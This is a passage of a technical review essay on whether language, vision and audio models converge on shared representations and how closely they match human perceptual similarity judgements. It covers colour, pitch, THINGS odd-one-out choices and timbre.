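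Among 24 existing text models, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to align better with vision (rank correlation 0.85 on COCO and 0.84 on the Wikipedia pictures), while model size had almost no correlation with alignment (−0.05 and 0.09). As with audio, the loss may partly measure how well a model represents short captions. The "augmentation-based" text models are also sentence encoders, which learned from pairs of related texts. Balestriero and LeCun note that the training pairs of one popular sentence encoder included captions from Flickr and COCO. If the models tested by Mashiah and colleagues were trained similarly, their training data already included human information about which sentences describe the same scene.

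### What this implies for next-word prediction

Next-word prediction can be written in the same form as a JEPA. If h(c) is the vector for the text so far and w_y is the vector for the word that comes next, the loss is

loss = −⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + ln Σ_v exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩

The first term pulls the preceding text towards the next word, and the second, a sum over the whole vocabulary, stops everything from collapsing together. The paired items are a passage and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expect language models to use some of their dimensions for wording. They present this as a prediction that their experiments support, because their theorems do not strictly cover next-word prediction. In the Flickr experiment, they estimated that the scene accounted for 61% of the next-word model's main directions, compared with 80% for the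 good-view model.

The loss also does not fully determine the similarity table. It determines how each passage relates to each possible next word, but not how passages relate to one another. Stretching all the passage vectors in some direction, and shrinking the word vectors in that direction to compensate, would change the nearest neighbours but leave every prediction the same. So even two perfect language models need not have the same similarity table, let alone share one with a vision model. In practice, language models' tables agree closely, so something besides the loss must constrain them, plausibly the preference for simple solutions.

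Both theories suggest that language models align only weakly with vision partly because of how they learn, not just because text leaves things out. They do not show that next-word prediction can never produce strong alignment. With enough text, different descriptions of the same scene will often have the same continuations, which links the descriptions indirectly. Huh and colleagues wrote that scale is "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient". The newer results support the view that scale may be inefficient. Whether it is sufficient is still uncertain, because alignment levelled off among the newer language models that Koepke and colleagues tested.

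### Do other modalities move towards language?

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that models of every modality converge towards the structure of language. They called this the Wittgensteinian representation hypothesis, after Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. Their evidence comes from 58 models: 29 language models, 22 vision models and 7 models of point clouds, which are sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes.

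A cycle-kNN round trip succeeded slightly more often when it started with neighbours in the language model than in the vision model. The average gap was only 0.010, but starting in the language model did better in 83% of the 638 pairs of models. The gap did not depend on model size. Gaps between point clouds and language were larger, and starting in the language model again did better.

The gap from which Zhang and colleagues infer that vision is moving towards language may simply reflect a difference in how spread out the two sets of representations are. They created pairs of artificial datasets with matching items and made one up to five times as spread out as the other. The gap grew steadily with the difference in spread, even though these data involved no language and no training.

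A difference in density is therefore enough to produce the asymmetry. We can expect such a difference simply because captions leave out most of what distinguishes one picture from another, so their vectors may cluster more tightly. Zhang and colleagues accept density as the mechanism and suggest that training compresses every modality towards the discrete structure of language, but they describe this as an interpretation, not a proof.

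The lack of dependence on size also fits poorly with the idea that vision models move toward language as they improve. If they did, we would expect some measure of their relationship to change between a model with 5.7 million parameters and one with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues treat the lack of dependence as a sign that the effect is robust. To show which type of model moves toward the other, researchers would have to follow models through training, or compare better and worse vision models with a fixed language model and then better and worse language models with a fixed vision model.

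They also cite the high agreement among language models as evidence that language is the endpoint. However, language models could agree more than vision models do because their training was more similar. All 29 language models learned by next-word prediction and 16 of them are versions of Qwen, while the vision models learned in several different ways.

Their symmetric scores also need caution. The average mutual kNN of 0.385 between vision and language is more than twice the highest score Huh and colleagues found on the same kind of test. It is far above the 0.154 that Balestriero and LeCun measured between DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-72B, one of the 29 language models. The scores within each modality come from the same calculations, so they are uncertain too.

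### A more deflationary account

The models may agree because people built them in similar ways and trained them on similar data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and that successful methods tend to suit the available hardware. Mashiah and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes alignment to overlapping datasets and tasks, similar input statistics and shared architectures.

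Shared architecture is the weakest of these explanations. In Balestriero and LeCun's Flickr experiments, an untrained text encoder agreed with a trained image model no more than expected by chance. On the Wikipedia pairs, agreement for the same architecture ranged from 0.088 to 0.184 depending on how it was trained. When Maniparambil and colleagues matched pictures to captions, a convolutional network did as well as DINOv2, a transformer.

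Shared content and human selection are harder to rule out as explanations for convergence. People photograph dogs, beaches and weddings, and they write about the same things. They also filter the pictures, choose which ones to caption and decide which sentences belong together. Good views depend on that last decision, whether a person or a captioning model makes it.

The PMI argument is compatible with this account. A contrastive learner recovers whatever co-occurs in its data, so if photographers and writers both favour sunsets over car parks, both models would overrepresent sunsets and converge on the world as people record it. One could test how much this matters by training one image model on web photographs and another on the same number of frames from cameras that nobody aims, then comparing both with the same language models.

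The galaxy study by Borrell and colleagues offers some evidence from outside this shared culture. The better image models shared more neighbours with a model of spectra, which are measurements of light and involve no captions. Habits common to photographers and caption writers can't explain that result. The images and spectra came from the same galaxies, which is the kind of common cause that Huh and colleagues propose.

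## Do text-only models recover the structure of human perception?

Testing whether models organise things as people perceive them requires a map of human perception made independently of the models. Psychologists have made such maps for decades. A match would be surprising for a language model trained only on text, because it learns about colours, tones and tastes only from what people wrote about them.

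### How psychologists map perception

The most direct method is to ask people how similar two things are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) played pairs of tones to 55 people, who rated each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely similar). The average ratings form a table with one row and one column per tone, like a model's similarity structure, so the scores used to compare two models can also compare a model with people.

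Another method counts mistakes. If people often identify one flavour as another, the two probably taste alike. Let p(x→y) be the share of trials on which people identify x as y. The similarity of x and y is then

s(x, y) = √[p(x→y) p(y→x) / (p(x→x) p(y→y))]

Suppose people recognise x 60% of the time and mistake it for y 20% of the time, and recognise y 50% of the time and mistake it for x 15% of the time. The similarity is √((0.20 × 0.15)/(0.60 × 0.50)), or about 0.32.

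Multidimensional scaling turns either kind of table into a map. It gives each item i a position zᵢ so that distances on the map come as close as possible to the dissimilarities δᵢⱼ:

minimise Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − δᵢⱼ)² over all pairs

With colours of the spectrum, the map is the familiar circle of hues. Such maps are controversial. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements don't follow the rules of distance. For example, a distance is the same in both directions, but people may find an ellipse more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse. The confusion formula can't capture this asymmetry because it gives the same value in both directions.

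CIELAB is a standard map of colour that places each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB roughly match the differences people see. A distance of about 2.3 is a just-noticeable difference, the smallest that people can detect under controlled conditions, according to *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026).

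### Colour words in language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether a language model's vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves. They used an earlier study in which 51 people each named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They took each word's vector from models such as BERT, averaging over 366 simple sentences like "the skirt is red".

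They compared the two similarity tables by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two tables agree on which of two pairs is more alike. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means it agreed with CIELAB on roughly 62% of such comparisons, against 50% by chance. The match was statistically significant but modest, and it came mostly from broad groups of similar colours rather than a consistent order within them.

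Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.23. Counts of the words that appear within one to three words of each colour term scored 0.11 to 0.17.

The match improved with model size, from 0.08 in the smallest of five BERT models to 0.24 in the largest. These scores use each model's best layer, which favours deeper models, but the average over layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.19.

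Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates, with much stronger results. For BERT, it explained about 76 percentage points more of the variation than a control with shuffled colours. But a linear map can fit well even if the word vectors are arranged nothing like colours. Each chip's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it. With only 18 words and about a thousand dimensions, the map can send each word to almost any point in CIELAB, and each chip then lands between the points for its names. Random word vectors would probably do well too. This may be why the word counts scored at least 70 on the same test.

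Warm colours such as red and yellow matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues link this to earlier work showing that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured and backgrounds are more often cool-coloured. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while those that describe a wide variety of nouns matched better. The match therefore seems to depend on how people use colour words as well as on how the colours look.

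### Similar colour maps from text and pictures

Huh and colleagues looked for the same colour structure in pictures. They took pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart in a collection of small photographs, and calculated how much more often each pair of colours appeared together than chance would predict (their PMI). They used multidimensional scaling to turn these values into a map, and made two more maps from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Once rotated, scaled and flipped to fit, all three maps roughly resembled CIELAB.

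This is a neat demonstration of their theory that co-occurrence in any modality leads to the same structure, but the maps are compared only by eye. The result from pictures also has a simple explanation. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface, whose colour changes gradually with the light, so similar colours would appear side by side in almost any photograph. Colour words don't have this property, since people rarely list the shades of a single surface. The two maps may resemble each other even though different patterns of co-occurrence produced them.

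### A weaker match in newer models

Loyola and colleagues reported a less favourable result. They tested five newer text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and one model that also takes images. They used thousands of descriptions that people had given to particular colours, rather than about 20 words. The descriptions ranged from plain ("dark green") to figurative ("garden's darkest night"). They used CKA to compare each layer's similarity table with CIELAB.

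Scores for these descriptions ranged from about 0 to 0.2. They were highest in the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last one. Loyola and colleagues place the peak in early to intermediate layers, but with samples of 122 English descriptions, three of the five text-only models peaked at layer 0, which holds the model's fixed word vectors before it processes any context. The best match in those three models therefore comes from much the same kind of information as FastText contains.

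Descriptions that included a basic colour term, such as "red" or "green", matched CIELAB about four times as well as those without one.

| Model | Basic colour term: best layer | Basic colour term: last layer | No basic term: best layer | No basic term: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
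| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The models' representations of colour descriptions matched each other across languages more closely than they matched CIELAB. When Loyola and colleagues compared representations of the same colours described in different languages, the average CKA was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception.

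Models with low scores can still contain information about colour. Loyola and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors to separate warm colours from cool ones, and the best, which used layer 6 of Mistral-7B, was 96.7% accurate. A classifier can use one direction in the vectors and ignore the rest, while CKA depends on whatever varies most, which could be the length or style of the description. Loyola and colleagues argue that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well such classifiers do, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant.

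### Why the colour results can all hold

The three studies tested the models differently. Abdou and colleagues and Huh and colleagues used common colour words, and the newer models also scored best on these. The newer study included figurative names, which may give the reader very little information about the colour. One was "petite amie", French for "girlfriend", which a model would be unlikely to place near the right colour.

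The type of model also matters. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words, so their last layers still have to represent the word at each position. The newer models were trained to predict the next word, so by the last layer the vector for "green" has to indicate what might follow it, such as "grass" or "tea". Similarity to other greens helps little with that. This would explain why the match drops sharply towards the output, where the classifiers also became less accurate.

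The earlier result was not especially strong either. A τ of 0.24 and a CKA of 0.2 are on different scales, so we can't tell which shows the closer match, but neither is evidence that a model has reproduced the colour map in any detail. The trend with size may also not continue. On the samples of 122 descriptions, the best layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored nearly the same, 0.257 and 0.254, though this is only one pair of models.

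### Asking a model to compare sensations

Marjieh and colleagues got much closer matches by asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate similarity, as one would ask a person. The models received every stimulus as text, with colours written as the hex codes that web pages use, such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt explained the task in a sentence or two, gave three worked examples with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair to rate from 0 to 1. The examples in the colour prompt were two shades of orange (0.76), a yellowish green and a bluish green (0.45), and red and light blue (0.02).

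The researchers collected ten ratings per pair, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data.

| Domain | Description in the prompt | Number of items | Best correlation with people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | 25 | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Level in decibels | 8 | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hex code | 14 | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | 16 | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
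| Taste | Name of the flavour | 10 | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Name of the instrument | 12 | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The colour figure was 0.89 in the 2023 preprint by Marjieh and colleagues and 0.84 in the published version. The researchers also measured how consistent people's own ratings were by comparing one half of the participants with the other, which gave 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants is therefore close to the best one could expect, though it is lower than the result for pitch. There is no such consistency measure for taste or timbre, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall there is due to the models.

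The three domains with the highest correlations are the ones where the prompt gave numbers, so some of the success may come from arithmetic. In the clearest case, loudness, the examples gave a similarity of 1 for identical tones, 0.51 for tones 1 decibel apart and 0.35 for tones 1.5 decibels apart. These points lie almost exactly on the curve e^(−0.7d), where d is the difference in decibels. A model could score highly by subtracting one decibel level from the other and applying this formula, without knowledge of how the tones sound.

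### The octave and the pitch spiral

Western listeners hear tones an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as especially similar. Their similarity ratings therefore fall as two tones move apart but rise again at 12 semitones, so subtracting one pitch from the other is not enough to reproduce them. The models' ratings showed the same pattern. The worked examples, which covered gaps of 4, 9 and 15 semitones, could have taught the models the general decline. But none of the examples was an octave, so the models must have learned the octave effect in training.

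Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings gave a spiral that rises with pitch and places each note directly above the same note an octave lower, the shape psychologists use to describe human pitch perception. But the spiral adds little evidence beyond the octave effect itself, because the researchers averaged the ratings for all pairs with the same gap before making the map. A table that depends only on the gap and has a peak at 12 semitones will tend to give a spiral.

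The human pitch ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. But they could have learned from music and psychology textbooks that notes an octave apart sound alike. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs that were exactly an octave apart. For consonants, it often used terms from phonetics, such as "fricative" and "bilabial". GPT-4 had evidently learned the relevant theory, though its explanations may not describe how it arrived at the ratings.

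The frequencies matched standard musical notes, so a model could have looked them up in a memorized conversion table. The researchers ruled this out by randomly shifting each frequency by a tenth of a semitone, after which GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments rose slightly, to 0.95.

### Does GPT-4 need to see the colours?

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so it is not a text-only model. But GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, and they also scored above 0.6 for pitch, loudness and colour. GPT-4 outscored them by about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15), although training on images would be expected to help mainly with colour. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to better training on text.

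They also varied how they presented the colours to GPT-4.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Names, such as "amber" | 0.79 |
| Pictures of the two colours | 0.77 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | 0.53 |

The result for names shows that GPT-4 doesn't need to calculate with hex codes. Pictures did no better than text, but the comparison slightly favours text, because the prompts with pictures had no worked examples and the researchers collected only one rating per pair for them. The human colour ratings are a classic dataset that other publications have reproduced, so unlike the pitch ratings, they could have been in the training data.

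In a further experiment, the models named 330 colours from their hex codes, choosing from 15 names. The researchers compared the models' groups of colours with people's, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English, while two separate groups of people agreed at about 0.75. In Russian, GPT-4 used separate words for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do, even though it was given the same hex codes. It did worse when the prompt gave CIELAB coordinates instead, and the researchers suggest that it relied on the many hex codes in web pages. GPT-4's performance looks more like knowledge of which names go with which codes than a general map of colour.

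### Answers and internal geometry

GPT-4's ratings matched human colour perception closely, while the vectors inside the newer open models matched CIELAB weakly. These findings are compatible. A model answering a question about two colours can use arithmetic, remembered facts and the examples in the prompt, whereas a similarity table made from its vectors shows only which differences are large inside the model. The relevant colour knowledge may be present but make up a small part of each vector, as the accurate warm-cool classifiers suggest.

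The two findings also come from different models, so some of the contrast may arise because GPT-4 is more capable. A fairer test would use one open model and compare its similarity ratings for a set of colour names with the similarities between its representations of those names in each layer.

A language model can easily report that lemons and canaries are yellow, but its representations may give that likeness less weight than people do. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well a language model's representations predict people's judgements of which objects are alike. The representations predicted 52% of the judgements correctly, compared with a ceiling of 68% set by how far people agree with one another. Errors were most frequent when people had judged mainly by colour, followed by texture and shape.

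The ratings come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so it is uncertain how current models would do on the six sensory domains. Newer models would probably score higher, but their results would be harder to interpret. Many of them learn from images and sound as well as text, and the pitch ratings have been public since 2023, so they may be in the models' training data.

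### Which words involve which senses

A broader test uses ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense or part of the body. People might rate "coffee" high for taste and smell, and "kick" high for the legs. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words, using the instructions that human raters had received.

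GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both matched people best on qualities that don't depend directly on the senses, such as whether a word is pleasant. The median correlations on these qualities were 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 on sensory and motor qualities. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, summarise the match with people as weaker for the senses and weakest for bodily movement.

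Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 partly because it had learned from images. For vision, the correlation with people rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, and the gains were generally largest for the qualities most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, including size.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by adding GPT-4o, which they assumed was similar in size to GPT-4 but which also handles sound and video. They compared the models' ratings of 3,611 words with people's ratings, and measured how well people agreed with each other by splitting the raters into two groups of ten.

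| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on hearing and much worse on vision, so adding more kinds of input did not bring the ratings closer to people's. GPT-4 matched human agreement on taste and smell, although none of these models can taste or smell. That comparison slightly favors the models, because their ratings were compared with the average of all the human raters, which is more reliable than an average of ten raters.

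GPT-3.5's scores may understate what it had learned from text. It gave the average word 3.97 out of 5 for touch, compared with 1.21 from people, which suggests that it misapplied the scale. The larger models also tended to give higher ratings than people did. For example, GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 for taste, while people rated it 2.67.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent finding that models' ratings improve substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. This training adds only people's numerical ratings of words, with no sights, sounds or movements. If it closes much of the gap between model and human ratings, that gap may have come more from how the original models used the rating scale than from a lack of information about the senses.

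## Do vision and audio models match human perception in their own modality?

Language models partly agree with vision and audio models. This agreement can be indirect evidence that language models have learned how the world looks and sounds to people, but only if the vision and audio models themselves match human perception. If a vision model represents things differently from the way people see them, a language model that agrees with it may differ from people in the same way.

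Even a fair match on both sides would not be enough. Suppose a vision model's distances between pictures correlate with people's at r₁ and with a language model's at r₂. The correlation between the language model and people can then be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.55, this is −0.40. A positive correlation is certain only if r₁² + r₂² is more than 1, for example when r₁ and r₂ are both above 0.71.

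### Picking the odd one out

Much of the recent work on vision uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. People looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, and researchers have published 4.7 million of these choices. With this task, people don't have to interpret a rating scale, and the third picture gives them a context for comparing the other two. They need one because similarity depends on context and has no single definition (*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, 2026). For example, a tomato and a fire engine go together when the third picture is a snowball, but the fire engine is the odd one out when the third picture is a cucumber.

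Researchers get a model's choice by calculating the similarity of each of the three pairs from the model's vectors. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. The upper limit, or noise ceiling, is well below 100% because people often disagree with each other. When about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, one person's answer matched the most common answer of the others 67.8% of the time.

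Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested 30 vision models, some of which had learned from captions. With their original vectors, the models agreed with people on 37% to 54% of triplets. The researchers then used millions of human choices to fit a linear map for each model, which raised agreement to between 51% and 61% on pictures left out of the fitting.

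| Model | What it learned from | Agreement before fitting | Agreement after fitting | Correlation between its distances before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Pictures with category labels | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.79 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | Captioned pictures | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.83 |
| VGG19 | Pictures with category labels | 46.8% | 55.7% | 0.66 |
| DINOv2 (large version) | Pictures without labels | 41.3% | 56.5% | 0.46 |
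| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Pictures with category labels | 36.9% | 50.7% | 0.38 |

Many of the comparisons with language models use DINOv2 as the vision model. It scored less than a quarter of the way from chance to the noise ceiling before fitting, and two thirds of the way after. Its vectors therefore contain much of the information people use to compare objects, but in very different proportions. The lower figure is the relevant one for shared structure, because scores such as mutual kNN and CKA use a model's vectors without fitting them to anything.

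The fitted scores are also a poor guide to which model is most like people. Avitan and Golan showed this by generating artificial choices from one fitted model, then fitting 20 models, including the original, to those choices. The original should have predicted them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million choices and less than half the time with 100,000. Fitting had pulled the models towards the same arrangement of objects and erased many of the differences between them.

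### Are larger vision models closer to people?

In an earlier study on the same data, *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a model's size and architecture made essentially no difference to how well it agreed with people. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures had a correlation of only 0.10 with this agreement. Among models with the same architecture, agreement varied substantially with the training objective. Models that had learned from captions, or from larger and more varied sets of labelled pictures, were clearly closer to people.

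This only partly fits Huh and colleagues' view that scale and varied data both drive convergence. More varied data brought vision models closer to human judgements, but greater size alone did not. If larger vision models are converging, it isn't clear that they are converging on the way people group objects.

The result is from 2022, and the newer figures are not a proper test of size, because the models differ in many other ways. Some pairs do fit the older finding. Before fitting, DeiT3, an image classifier with 631 million parameters, agreed with people on 46.5% of triplets, and ResNet-50, a classifier with 26 million, agreed on 45.7%. Some of the unfitted scores may be slightly too low, because Avitan and Golan used inner products, and Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that cosine similarity nearly always does as well or better.

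### What people use and image models miss

An overall score doesn't show what a model gets wrong. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind the choices. They took the 4.7 million human choices and generated 20 million more from VGG-16, an image classifier. For each set, they described every object by a short list of non-negative numbers, fitted to predict the choices. Each position in the list is a dimension, such as "food-related" or "round". They used 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's.

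The two resulting similarity tables correlated at 0.55. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overlap, so the match was not due to a few broad distinctions. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, rated most of the human ones as semantic, meaning that they concerned what a thing is or what it is for. They rated many more of the network's dimensions as visual or a mixture of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same lean towards visual properties, although it was weaker in CLIP.

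Dimensions that looked alike in people and VGG-16 often covered different things. Both had an animal dimension, but some animals scored low on the network's version, while cages and mesh scored high. A "string" dimension in the network also included thin, curvy objects that were not string.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that models captured food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects associated with royalty. A crown and a throne don't look alike, so a model can group them only if something in its training links them.

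Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later separated broad comparisons from fine ones in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They collected new odd-one-out choices and tested several vision models before and after further training on human-like judgements. To get enough judgements for this training, they fitted one large model to the THINGS choices and used it to label triplets of ImageNet pictures.

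| What the three pictures show | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models could agree with people more often than people agreed with each other because the researchers compared the models with the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's. Before the extra training, most models were good at telling categories apart but poor at judging which categories belong together. One classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. It agreed with people on 36% of broad comparisons, barely above guessing. Two versions of Gemini, which learn from text as well as pictures, did about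 as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

The two studies rank the untreated models differently. A transformer trained as a classifier did best on THINGS in Avitan and Golan's tests, but a smaller classifier of the same general design did worst on the new broad comparisons, where DINOv2 did best. The model versions and training data may differ between the studies, but a single test is still weak grounds for calling any of these models the most human-like.

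It is also debatable how much people's choices reflect perception, because the pictures show familiar objects with names, so people can draw on what they know as well as what they see. The emphasis on meaning does not seem to come from the instructions, since Mahner and colleagues got nearly the same choices when they asked people to attend to the whole image instead of the object. But they leave open whether the human visual system relies on mainly visual properties to recognise objects. If it does, a vision model could resemble human vision quite well and still disagree with people's considered judgements.

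### Similarity of timbre

Timbre is what distinguishes a clarinet from a trumpet when both play the same note equally loudly. It is a purer test of perception than THINGS because listeners compare sounds rather than objects they can name, though many will still recognise the instrument.

*Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) combines 21 datasets from 11 published listening studies. Together they contain 334 sounds and 2,614 similarity ratings of pairs of sounds, each averaged over several listeners. The sounds include recorded instruments, synthesizer tones and artificial hybrids of two instruments. No dataset has more than 24 sounds, because the number of pairs to rate grows with the square of the number of sounds.

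For each audio model, they calculated the distance between the vectors for every rated pair, then rescaled both the distances and the ratings from 0 to 1 within each dataset. They compared the two in five ways. One is the average absolute difference between distance and rating. The other four use only the order. For each sound, they compare how the model and the listeners ranked the rest of the dataset by similarity to it.

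Triplet agreement is the easiest of these to interpret. Suppose listeners rate a clarinet as 0.3 away from an oboe and 0.6 away from a trumpet. The triplet counts as agreement if the model's vector for the clarinet is also closer to the oboe's than to the trumpet's. Triplets in which the two ratings differ by 0.1 or less are excluded, since listeners may not have heard a real difference. Random distances would score 50%.

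Of the 18 representations tested, many of those from trained models did worse than mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a few dozen numbers that summarise the broad shape of a sound's spectrum. MFCCs come from a fixed formula, with no learning. Training on human judgements did not necessarily help either. CDPAM, which was trained on people's ratings of distorted speech, did poorly on musical timbre.

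The best results came from "style embeddings", which researchers originally developed for copying the style of one picture onto another. A network's inner layers contain many channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it appears in the spectrogram. A style embedding summarizes these responses without recording their positions. One version keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, and another keeps how strongly each pair of channels responds together. Two notes with the same texture can then have similar vectors even if their details fall at slightly different times or frequencies. The mean-and-deviation version, taken from several layers of a CLAP model, clearly performed best.

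Tian and colleagues also trained a network to estimate a synthesizer's settings from its sound. Its style embeddings matched human judgements well through nearly all of training, but the final vector, which it used for the task, matched them less as training went on. So the layer that is best for a model's task may be the wrong one to test for perceptual structure, and a low score for one vector does not show that the whole model lacks that structure.

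Braun and Finkelstein (2026), in *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings*, used the same benchmark and published exact figures for triplet agreement.

| Representation | What it learned from | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | Captioned sounds | 70.8–71.8% |
| Their three audio encoders | Synthesizer sounds and settings | 68.1–71.3% |
| MFCCs | Nothing | 68.7% |
| PANN | Labelled clips | 61.4% |

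PANN and the three encoders have similar architectures, so the difference between them probably comes from training. PANN learned to name sound events, which involves ignoring some differences in timbre, since a dog's bark should get the same label whether it is rough or clear. The other encoders learned from sounds that all had the same pitch, so the sounds differed mainly in timbre. The listening studies had a similar design, so the benchmark may suit these encoders particularly well.

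Neither study reports how often one group of listeners would agree with another on these triplets, so it is unclear how far 72% is from the highest achievable score. The benchmark also can't test pitch or loudness, because the original experimenters held both roughly constant within most datasets. A model could score perfectly without capturing the similarity between notes an octave apart, which GPT-3 reproduced from text.

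### Words for timbre

An audio model may order sounds much as listeners do without connecting them to the words listeners use. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (Deng, Pardo and Pappas, 2026) tested this connection in four models trained to match sounds with text. In an existing dataset, 34 musically trained listeners had rated 61 Chinese and Western instruments on 16 descriptions, such as "bright" and "raspy". For each description, the researchers correlated the listeners' ratings with the similarity between the word's vector and each instrument's vector.

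The average correlation was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, the best of the four models, and between −0.011 and 0.027 for the others. MS-CLAP, the model family behind the winning style embedding, averaged 0.027. The comparison isn't exact, because the style embedding came from inner layers and the word test used the final vectors. Still, a model can evidently order sounds well by timbre without representing timbre words well, even if it has learned from captions, which seldom describe the quality of a sound.

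The models did better with large, deliberate changes. The researchers applied effects to recordings of a guitar, a piano and an ensemble, using settings that people had associated with particular words, and raised the strength in five steps. LAION-CLAP's vector for the recording tended to move towards the word in 83% of cases with reverberation, compared with 62% with equalization, which boosts or cuts particular frequencies. The most reliable words included "haunting", "church" and "spacious". Reverberation may work better because it suggests a place, and captions often mention places.

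### Round sounds and round shapes

Most people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech language models for this effect, known as sound symbolism. The models take in recorded speech and answer in text, and four also accept images, which allows a comparison of sight and hearing within one system. Because all eight combine modalities, they don't bear directly on convergence between separately trained models.

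The researchers asked the models to rate 536 spoken made-up words for roundness and pointedness. They also asked the four models that accept images to rate 90 abstract shapes in the same way. The table covers those four.

| Comparison with people | Spoken words | Human ceiling | Shapes | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
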